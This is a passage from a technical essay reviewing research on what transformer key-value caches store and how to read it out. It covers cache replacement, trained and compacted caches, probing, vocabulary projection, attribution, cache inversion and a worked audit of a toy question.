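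One donor consisted of zeros. A "blank" donor came from a prompt with the same chat formatting, in which the letter "a" filled the space of the user's text. Three donors came from other programming prompts, one asking for the same algorithm on a different problem, one for a different algorithm from the same family, and one for an algorithm from another family.

Qwen3-4B normally solved 90% of a sample of 100 GSM8K problems. With the blank donor in the last six of its 36 layers, it solved 88%, even when the replacement came before the first generated token. When the replacement started at layer 27, the model solved 87% if it had first generated 25 tokens of its answer. Zeros lowered accuracy much more. When they were used before any tokens were generated, accuracy was 1% if the replacement started at layer 27 and 48% if it started at layer 30. Accuracy was normal only if the replacement started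 at layer 33 or later.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues summarise each condition with the smallest $W$ at which a model keeps 75% of its normal accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, zeros required about 60 more tokens than the blank donor from layer 15 and about 115 more from layer 24. Large values of $W$ need some caution. With zeros from layer 27, the model reached 87% accuracy only after about 170 tokens, but the median answer was 147 tokens long, so more than half of the answers were probably complete before the replacement could affect them.

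The prompt's content can become unnecessary for two reasons. The layers below $L$ still read the original prompt, so success at $W = 0$ suggests that the model has finished most of its retrieval before the last few layers. The benefit of waiting suggests that the generated tokens' own keys and values can also take over content from the prompt. Once the answer states that Ann has five pies, for example, the model no longer needs the prompt for that number. The experiment does not distinguish between content stated in the answer and content carried only by its internal vectors.

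The researchers conclude that the upper layers need the form of the prompt but not its content. But the zeros in their comparison also dilute attention. A key of zeros scores 0 with every query, so it adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax total, while its value contributes nothing. With 1,000 such positions, a useful token with a score of 5 would receive only 13% of the attention. Zeros also erase the attention sink at the start of the prompt, whereas the blank donor supplies one. A working sink may therefore be a large part of what the researchers call form, and they leave open which elements of the formatting matter.

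In the lower layers, the wrong content did more harm than no content. On the programming tasks, models recovered after the fewest generated tokens with the blank donor and after the most with a donor from another family of algorithms. This fits Dinh and colleagues' exchange experiment, in which models followed whatever the replacement cache contained. Every donor replaced keys and values together, so the study shows in which layers and for how long the prompt's content matters, but not whether the keys or the values hold it.

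### Caches trained by gradient descent

In an ordinary cache, the key and the value at a token come from the same residual stream vector. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) removed this link in *Cartridges*. They froze a language model and trained each key and value in a short cache as a separate vector, until the cache could replace a document of 100,000 tokens or more.

Training the cache to predict the document's own text made it memorise the document, but the model then handled other kinds of question badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore had the model hold conversations with itself about pieces of the document. They trained the cache $Z$ so that the model's predictions for a conversation $x$ matched those it made with the relevant piece $c$ in view:

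$$\min_Z \sum_{x,\,c} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\, p(\cdot \mid c, x_{<t}) \;\|\; p(\cdot \mid Z, x_{<t}) \,\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaged over their tests, the trained caches matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory. Two caches trained separately on different companies' annual reports also worked when the researchers simply joined them, as one would expect of a memory that grows by appending pairs.

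The vectors a cache started from before training strongly affected its accuracy. On LongHealth, a test about patients' medical records, caches that started as random vectors reached an accuracy of 29.9%. Starting from the keys and values of random tokens raised this to 51.3%, and starting from those of the document's first tokens raised it to 55.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from starting with vectors of the kind the model normally produces, and little of it from taking them from the right text.

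In *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, Diaz (2025) proposes that this is because training mostly keeps the initial keys as addresses and writes the document into the values. Between checkpoints of a cache for Llama 3.2 3B, the values often rotated ten times as far as the keys. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change of the same size rotates a longer vector less, and Hariri and colleagues found that keys are longer than values.

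Diaz also combined the values of a cache trained on the medical records with the keys of a cache trained on a financial report or, for Qwen, a research paper. Diaz then asked 200 questions about the patients, each with five options, so guessing would get about 40 right.

| Model | Correct with original keys | Correct with exchanged keys | Correct both times | Expected overlap if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
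| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 57 | 40 | 20 |

The totals fell only slightly, and the combined caches still did better than a model with no cache. But many answers changed, with Llama 3.1 8B losing 42 of its 76 correct answers and gaining 34 others. Some of these changes may be luck, since all the scores are low. The overlap is still larger than chance, so the values continued to supply some of the same content. Diaz trained these caches for only about a fifth as long as the best ones in the original work.

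Diaz calls the keys "shareable routers", but the exchange cannot show that keys from one document's ordinary cache would work for another document. Both caches started from the same text, a Wikipedia article about gradients. If the keys barely changed after that, the exchange replaced them with near copies, and one would expect a mild effect.

More strikingly, the keys of an article about gradients could serve as addresses for medical records. An address does not have to describe its content, as long as the right queries reach it. This supports the causal claim for caches whose values can adapt, but it provides little evidence about the representational claim, because the keys and values of an ordinary cache cannot be separated in this way. Diaz suggests training a cache with its keys completely frozen, which would test more directly how much the keys need to learn.

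### Keeping keys and refitting values

The cheapest way to shorten a cache is to drop some of its pairs. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective*, derive a measure of what the remaining pairs are worth. They replace the softmax with a linear map and treat future queries as random, with covariance $\Lambda$. The information that passes from the query to the output is then

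$$\tfrac{1}{2} \log\det\big(I + \Sigma^{-1}\, U K \Lambda K^\top U^\top\big),$$

where the rows of $K$ are the remaining keys, the columns of $U$ are the corresponding values after the output matrix, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. Keys determine which directions of the query can have an effect, and values determine what that effect is. A pair is worthless if no likely query reaches its key or if its value adds nothing. The formula assumes this division, so it cannot serve as evidence for it, but it explains why a good rule for dropping pairs has to consider both halves.

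Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, go further and rewrite the pairs that remain. Their method starts from how attention combines two blocks of text, $A$ and $B$. If $o_A$ and $o_B$ are the outputs from each block alone, the joint output is

$$\frac{M_A\, o_A + M_B\, o_B}{M_A + M_B}, \qquad M = \sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}.$$

A shorter block can replace $A$ without affecting anything else if it has the same output $o_A$ and the same mass $M_A$ for every relevant query. Matching the output alone is not enough, because a block with too little mass would lose influence as the conversation continues.

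The method first collects typical queries, for instance while the model repeats the document. It then keeps a subset of the original keys, such as those that receive the most attention. Each remaining key gets a bias $\beta_j$, which the model adds to its score to restore the missing mass. A bias of $\log 20$ makes one key count as much as 20 copies of it. Finally, the method discards the old values and calculates new ones. If $X$ contains the new attention weights for the collected queries and $Y$ the original outputs, the best values in the least-squares sense are

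$$C_v = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

Fitting the biases and values for a text of 60,000 tokens took about four seconds. On questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B scored 0.444 with the full cache and 0.104 without the paper. With 1% of the cache and fitted biases and values, it scored 0.338, compared with 0.188 for a method that only drops tokens.

Zweiger and colleagues' method keeps old keys and computes new values for a mostly algebraic reason, so this choice adds little evidence that keys are reusable and values hold the content. Once the attention weights are fixed, the output is linear in the values, so the best values have an exact formula. Zweiger and colleagues found no such formula for keys, which act through an exponential. They also report that the method still works reasonably well with the original values and no biases, so a good selection of existing key-value pairs preserves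 much of what the model needs.

Using only existing keys seems to become a limitation when very few are kept. When the cache was reduced a hundredfold, the trained caches of Eyuboglu and colleagues did better on the medical records. Zweiger and colleagues attribute this partly to gradient descent being able to create keys that were not in the original cache.

Refitting also changes what a position's value contains. The new value reproduces, as closely as possible, what the head used to collect from many tokens, including those whose keys are gone. After compaction, the key at "pie" might lead to content that the model originally stored at a dozen other words.

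## Reading information out of keys and values

Researchers can inspect four objects to learn what a head has stored or passed on, but each gives only partial information.

| Object | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Where the head read | What it got there |
| Key | Which queries can find the position | Whether any query does |
| Value | What the head would hand over | Whether the head reads there |
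| Weight times $W_O v$ | What the head delivered | Whether later layers use it |

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the attention map the readable half of a head and the values the opaque half, because nothing in training gives a value's individual coordinates a meaning people could name. The map is easy to plot, but it shows only which positions the head attends to, not what earlier heads have written there.

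The delivered vector, $\alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$, is the safest object to examine. Luger and colleagues use it instead of raw values when they look for clusters in a head's behaviour.

### Probing keys and values separately

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the position of "pie" in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" carries Ann's name. A linear probe gives each name $n$ a score $w_n \cdot k + b_n$, where $k$ is the key at "pie" in one head, and predicts the name with the highest score. The researcher trains a second probe on the values in the same way.

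What a high accuracy means depends on the choice of texts. If Ann appears only in texts where she loves pie, the probe can succeed by detecting that Ann is in the text. Every text should contain both names, with Ann loving pie in half of the texts and Pete loving it in the other half. The order of the pairs should also vary, or the probe could infer the name from the pair's position.

A linear probe on a key can't find anything that a linear probe on the (normalised) residual stream would miss, because

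$$p \cdot (W_K x) = (W_K^\top p) \cdot x.$$

A linear probe on keys or values can therefore do no better than one on the residual stream, and a gap in accuracy shows what $W_K$ or $W_V$ has discarded. Changing the basis does not affect what a linear probe can find, but a penalty on the probe's weights can make its accuracy depend on the basis. In a rotary model, it is better to probe keys before rotation, so that the same content has the same coordinates at every position.

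Probes also need controls. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label. A control task gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, we can learn little about the model from its accuracy on the real ones. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes whether models represent the direction of cause and effect, also keeps each prompt and its reversed version together in either the training data or the test data, so the probe is never trained on one half of a pair and tested on the other.

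These controls catch real errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small nonlinear probes to name an object's colour. The probes placed the right colour among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time, but by exploiting how common each colour was. The control task exposed six such false positives.

### Facts that a probe finds and the model does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could recover nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nested structure.

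Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and removing a few distance directions had almost no effect. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a 0-to-1 scale, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. The model seemed to rely on the lookup rather than on the decodable depth and distance information. However, when Sharma, Dawes and Raval intervened on queries and keys instead of the stream, they found that depth and distance do help direct attention. Information that appears unused after one kind of intervention may therefore still be part of an address.

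In *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the cache in two models that answer questions about images. They trained a decoder to rebuild the image from cached keys and values, which showed how much visual content each of 16 regions retained. They then blocked attention to one region at a time and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. The correlation between the two measures was −0.01 in one model and −0.05 in the other, neither reliably different from zero.

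Attention did slightly better, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.12, but that accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much a region mattered. Some of the weakness comes from the test, because several regions can carry the same information, and removing one may then do little harm even if the model uses it. Removing all the visual keys and values lowered the log-probability by 8.1 and 9.9. The decoder read keys and values together, so the experiment can't show which of them held the unused content.

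### Projecting values into the vocabulary

A probe needs training data and a property chosen in advance. Vocabulary projection, often called the logit lens, needs neither. The researcher takes a cached value, multiplies it by the head's output matrix, and then applies the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final residual stream into word scores:

$$\text{scores} = W_U W_O v.$$

In practice, the model applies its final normalisation before $W_U$. Sorting the scores gives a list of words that the value would promote if it reached the output directly. If the value at "pie" holds Ann's name in this form, "Ann" should be near the top.

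The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes how this method can reveal the names a head copies. The method's main limitation is that it assumes intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as the output vocabulary. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) notes that this assumption often fails in middle layers. A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, can recover predictions that the plain projection misses.

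Correcting the coordinates won't help if the vector doesn't stand for a word. Nadaf studied function vectors, which are differences between a model's average activations with and without worked examples of a task. Adding one to the residual stream can make the model perform the task, such as giving a word's opposite. Even vectors that produced the right behaviour in over 90% of cases projected to incoherent lists of words. Nadaf concludes that they encode what to compute rather than the answer. Function vectors are not cached values, but projection could fail in the same way for any value whose content is an instruction or a reference.

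A reference to a name can look empty when it is projected through the output matrix. Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates, for "Ann", for "Pete" and for "the second person mentioned". One head writes $u = (0,0,1)$, and the output matrix reads only the first two coordinates. The projection gives both names a score of 0, as if the head had written nothing. A later head builds its query from the third coordinate, and this query scores 4 against the key at "Ann" and 0 against the key at "Pete". The later head therefore puts 98% of its attention on "Ann" and copies the name to the output.

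To read a reference, the researcher has to project it through the component that uses it. For a later head with matrices $W_Q^{(2)}$ and $W_K^{(2)}$, the relevant quantity is

$$u^\top W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} x_j,$$

which shows how strongly $u$ directs that head to each position $j$. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) makes the same point about indirect effects in general. If a component's output reaches the prediction through a later head's OV circuit, the projection has to include that circuit. Leaving it out reads a side effect of the component, and a plausible list of words can then give an illusory interpretation.

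Many heads give readable words when their outputs are projected onto the vocabulary. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) projected the outputs of the five most influential heads for each image. Most gave words related to the image, but some gave nothing readable. Readable words are a useful clue to what a value contains, but their absence is almost no evidence that the value is empty.

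### Attribution through reads and writes

QK attribution splits an attention score into interactions between pairs of features, and OV attribution does the same for what a head writes. Together they can connect an address with the component that wrote it. In the text about a trip to Zambia, where a head attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a", QK attribution identified a Zambia feature in the key at "a". To find where this feature came from, Luger and colleagues ranked all heads by how strongly they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier word connected with Zambia. They found a head whose OV circuit writes exactly the Zambia features that the later head reads.

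This kind of tracing depends on a good set of features, and an explanation of one example may not hold for others, as with the head that stopped at 1986. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that needs no trained features and also covers feed-forward layers. It treats both kinds of layer as the same operation, $\phi(S)\,U$, in which scores $S$ pass through a function $\phi$ and select from values $U$. In attention, $\phi$ is the softmax and the entries are positions in the text. In a feed-forward layer, $\phi$ is the activation function and the entries are the layer's fixed key-value pairs.

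The method runs the model once, holds all the selections at their actual values, and works backwards from the predicted word. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the word's score, which it calls credit. A component with credit $I$ divides it among its entries:

$$I_i = I\, \frac{\phi(S)_i\,(U_i \cdot d)}{\sum_k \phi(S)_k\,(U_k \cdot d)},$$

where $d$ is the direction that matters for the prediction, or, further back, the layer's own output. When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the denominator becomes tiny and the shares explode. The method therefore never lets it fall below 80% of the sum of the terms' absolute sizes.

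Suppose the values in the two-item memory are unit vectors for Pete and Ann, and let $d$ be Ann minus Pete. The item at "pie" contributes $0.88 \times 1$ and the item at "jam" contributes $0.12 \times (-1)$, so the head's credit is their sum, 0.76. The floor on the denominator is 0.80, so "pie" receives $0.76 \times 0.88/0.80 = 0.84$ and "jam" receives −0.11.

Next, an attention head splits each entry's credit into three equal parts, one each for the components that wrote the key, the value and the query. In the example, each part of the credit for "pie" is 0.28. A feed-forward layer's values are fixed weights, so all its credit goes to the components that built the score. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the input tokens.

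Chen and colleagues compared the method with interventions in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each component influences the selections of later layers. Within a layer, these scores had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the damage from removing the component's influence.

Another test checked whether UNPACK distinguishes keys, queries and values in a known circuit. When GPT-2 completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice", certain heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. On the query side of the copying heads, UNPACK found the suppressing heads in all cases, with a median rank of 1. On the key side, it found them in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. The suppressing heads get their own information through their values, which carry a signal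 about position rather than a name, so a vocabulary projection could easily miss this signal too.

The method has two weaknesses as a way of comparing keys with values. The equal split is a convention, so it can't show whether the key or the value at "pie" mattered more. Credit also measures how much a component contributed, not what would happen without it. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, even when Chen and colleagues eliminated the task by removing the repeated name. They suggest that these components act like a constant bias. The way the method divides credit for a key may contribute to the high credit, because it counts everything that raises the score at the chosen position, including parts that raise the scores at all positions equally and so cancel in the softmax.

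### How much the cache reveals

If keys and values contain so much, their average might serve as a summary of a text. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, joined each key to its value in Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the result over all tokens, heads and layers. They used this vector to classify short texts and compared it with an embedding from a Google model trained for such tasks, and with random vectors. The table gives the accuracy:

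| Task | Averaged cache | Trained embedding | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a product review is counterfactual | 0.353 | 0.882 | 0.522 |
| Type of encyclopedia entry | 0.594 | 0.948 | 0.072 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 0.625 | 0.886 | 0.327 |
| Topic of a tweet | 0.371 | 0.711 | 0.159 |

The average clearly contains information about topic and sentiment, but far less than the trained embedding makes available, and it did worse than random vectors on the first task. Xing and colleagues' results for the averaged residual stream match the cache's to four decimal places on all four tasks. This is probably a reporting error, so these results can't show whether the cache is better or worse than the stream.

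Averaging also destroys the part of the memory that matters most for a question like "Who loves pie?". If the keys stand only for foods and the values only for people, the average over the two items is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(k_{\text{jam}} + k_{\text{pie}}) \quad \text{joined to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_{\text{Pete}} + v_{\text{Ann}}),$$

whoever loves which. The average over heads loses more, because every head has its own coordinates. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the keys of different heads become much more similar after a suitable rotation. Averaging them without that rotation mixes coordinates that have nothing to do with each other.

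Someone with access to the individual vectors can recover far more. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts lead to different internal states in transformer language models, and reports reconstructing exact texts from those states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that recovery has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

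This result matters for privacy because companies that run models store and share caches. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) shows that an attacker who obtains the cached keys and values can reconstruct what a user wrote. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports a case in which most of a 4,112-token medical prompt was recovered using only the internal states of a middle layer of Llama 3. A cache therefore needs the same protection as the text itself.

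Reconstruction also limits what we can conclude from a probe. If the internal states determine the whole text, a powerful enough decoder could recover the text and answer any question about it. High accuracy would then show what the decoder can compute rather than what the model has already computed, which is why researchers prefer simple probes.

### Reading topic words from keys

In a second experiment on their seven models, Dinh and colleagues tried to read a text's topic from its keys. They suspected that a model uses distinctive words as cues to retrieve what it remembers. They took 512-token passages from famous novels and kept those for which the model could reproduce the next 40 tokens. GPT-4o chose 20 keywords for each book. The researchers then averaged each coordinate of the keys over those keywords and ranked the coordinates, which they call neurons. In every model, one coordinate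 ranked far above the others.

They also used the top coordinates in reverse, to extract the words that activate those coordinates most. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Llama-2-7B gave "alice", "dormouse", "caterpillar" and "mushroom", but also "hastily", "timidly" and "frightened".

Two details of the ranking could produce such results even if the coordinates are unrelated to topics. First, the ranking uses the average over keywords without subtracting the average over other words. The research on compression found that a few key coordinates are large for almost every token, so these would rank highly for any list of words. Second, a word's score is the sum over its tokens. If a coordinate has the value 2 for every token, a word split into three tokens scores 6 and a single-token word scores 2. A book's distinctive words are often rare, and rare words usually have more tokens.

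To test whether the keywords matter, Dinh and colleagues set their keys to zero in one to four heads per model, and in all heads of OLMo 2. They describe this as equivalent to preventing any word from attending to the keywords. But a zero key still scores 0 and takes part in the softmax, as in the experiment with caches of zeros, so the keyword at position $j$ receives the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq j} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

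In the two-item memory, setting the key for pie to zero lowers its weight from 0.88 to 0.27. If the other scores are negative, the same change can increase attention. Suppose two ordinary words score −2 and the keyword scores −4. Setting the keyword's key to zero raises its weight from 0.06 to 0.79. To block attention completely, the researchers would have had to set the score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does.

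The comparison with random words is still informative, because their keys were zeroed in the same way. In most models, zeroing the keywords' keys reduced the model's recall of the passage more than zeroing the keys of equally many random words. The effect was strongest in OLMo 2, the only model in which keys were zeroed in every head. In the two Llama 2 models, it made little difference whether the zeroed keys belonged to keywords or random words. Dinh and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2's small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Another possible reason is that the two or three heads they chose in those models have little to do with recalling the passages.

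Another result counts against the idea that topic words are the main cues. A separate method selects the words most relevant to the model's output, and for *Alice* these included "be", "in" and "her". Zeroing the keys of the words selected by this method reduced recall the most. However, these common words occur more often, so the intervention changed more positions.

The freedom to choose a basis further weakens the claim about single neurons. Even in a rotary model, rotating the keys and queries by 45 degrees in one coordinate pair can change a key from $(3, 0)$ to about $(2.1, 2.1)$. This replaces one dominant neuron with two weaker ones without changing the model's behavior. Similarly, lengthening a head's keys and shortening its queries by the same factor could move that head to the top of the ranking.

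A coordinate that responds to keywords from several books may well be a stable property of one trained model, but a large value doesn't show that the coordinate matters for retrieval. Ranking coordinates by their contribution to the scores, $q \cdot k$, would at least remove the dependence on scale. Setting a whole key to zero has the same effect in every basis, so only the choice of heads in that experiment depends on the coordinates.

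### An audit of "Who loves pie?"

Suppose a model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" and answers "Ann". To find out whether the model got the name from the first "pie", a researcher can combine the methods above.

The first step is to find where the answer can be decoded. Separate probes on the keys and values at each position, trained on texts with both names, would detect Ann's name at "Ann" in the first layer, because the word is there. They would detect it at "pie" only after an earlier head has copied information to that position. Suppose they find the name in both the key and the value at "pie" from layer 10 onwards.

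Next, the researcher checks whether any head reads there by computing $\alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$ for each head from "pie" to the end of the prompt and looking for large vectors. The search also has to include the second "pie", inside the question, because a head could read the first "pie" from that position and pass on the information.

The third step replaces the values that these heads read at "pie" with those from "Eve loves pie, Tom loves jam". Values are not rotated, so the researcher can move them from the third token to the seventh without adjustment. In the new text, the person who loves pie has a different name and comes first, so each possible payload would produce a different pattern of answers. The researcher makes this replacement twice, once with every attention weight fixed at its original value and once with later heads allowed to change where they read.

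| What the model uses from the value at "pie" | Answer with fixed weights | Answer with free weights |
|---|---|---|
| The person's name | Eve | Eve |
| A reference to the person's place in the list | Ann | Pete |
| A reference to the word "Eve" | Ann | No clear answer |
| Nothing | Ann | Ann |

Fixing the attention weights isolates content that a head delivers directly, but it also prevents a reference from having any effect, because a reference works by changing where later heads read. A researcher who tested only with fixed weights would wrongly conclude that a reference was unused. The results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a small model such as Gemma-2-2B would show one of the middle two patterns, or a mixture of them.

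In the fourth step, the researcher tests the keys' role as addresses by swapping the keys at "jam" and "pie", leaving the values in place and letting the attention weights change. In a rotary model, the swap must happen before rotation so that each key gets the angle for its new position. If the keys determine where the heads attend, attention should move to "jam" and the answer should become "Pete". If attention moves but the answer stays the same, the name probably also reaches the output by another route. If attention doesn't move, the heads may be finding "pie" by its position.

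The probes found Ann's name in the key as well as in the value. To test whether the key's copy matters, the researcher can remove from the key only the directions that its probe uses. If attention and the answer stay the same, the name is probably in the key only because the key and value are projected from the same residual stream. The researcher also has to block other routes before concluding that any information is unused, because later heads can compensate for its removal.

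The same steps can help explain a wrong answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and then ask for the first key's word. The models often answered with the wrong word. When Qwen2.5-3B did so with 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

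Karim and colleagues conclude that the model had the answer but did not use it. Retrieval had at least brought the correct word to the end of the prompt. But the residual stream there may contain both the correct word and the one the model output, and a probe trained only on wrong answers could learn to pick the word the model did not output. The correct word might then be present without anything marking it as correct. Repeating the correct pair near the question raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400, even with 1,024 tokens of filler.
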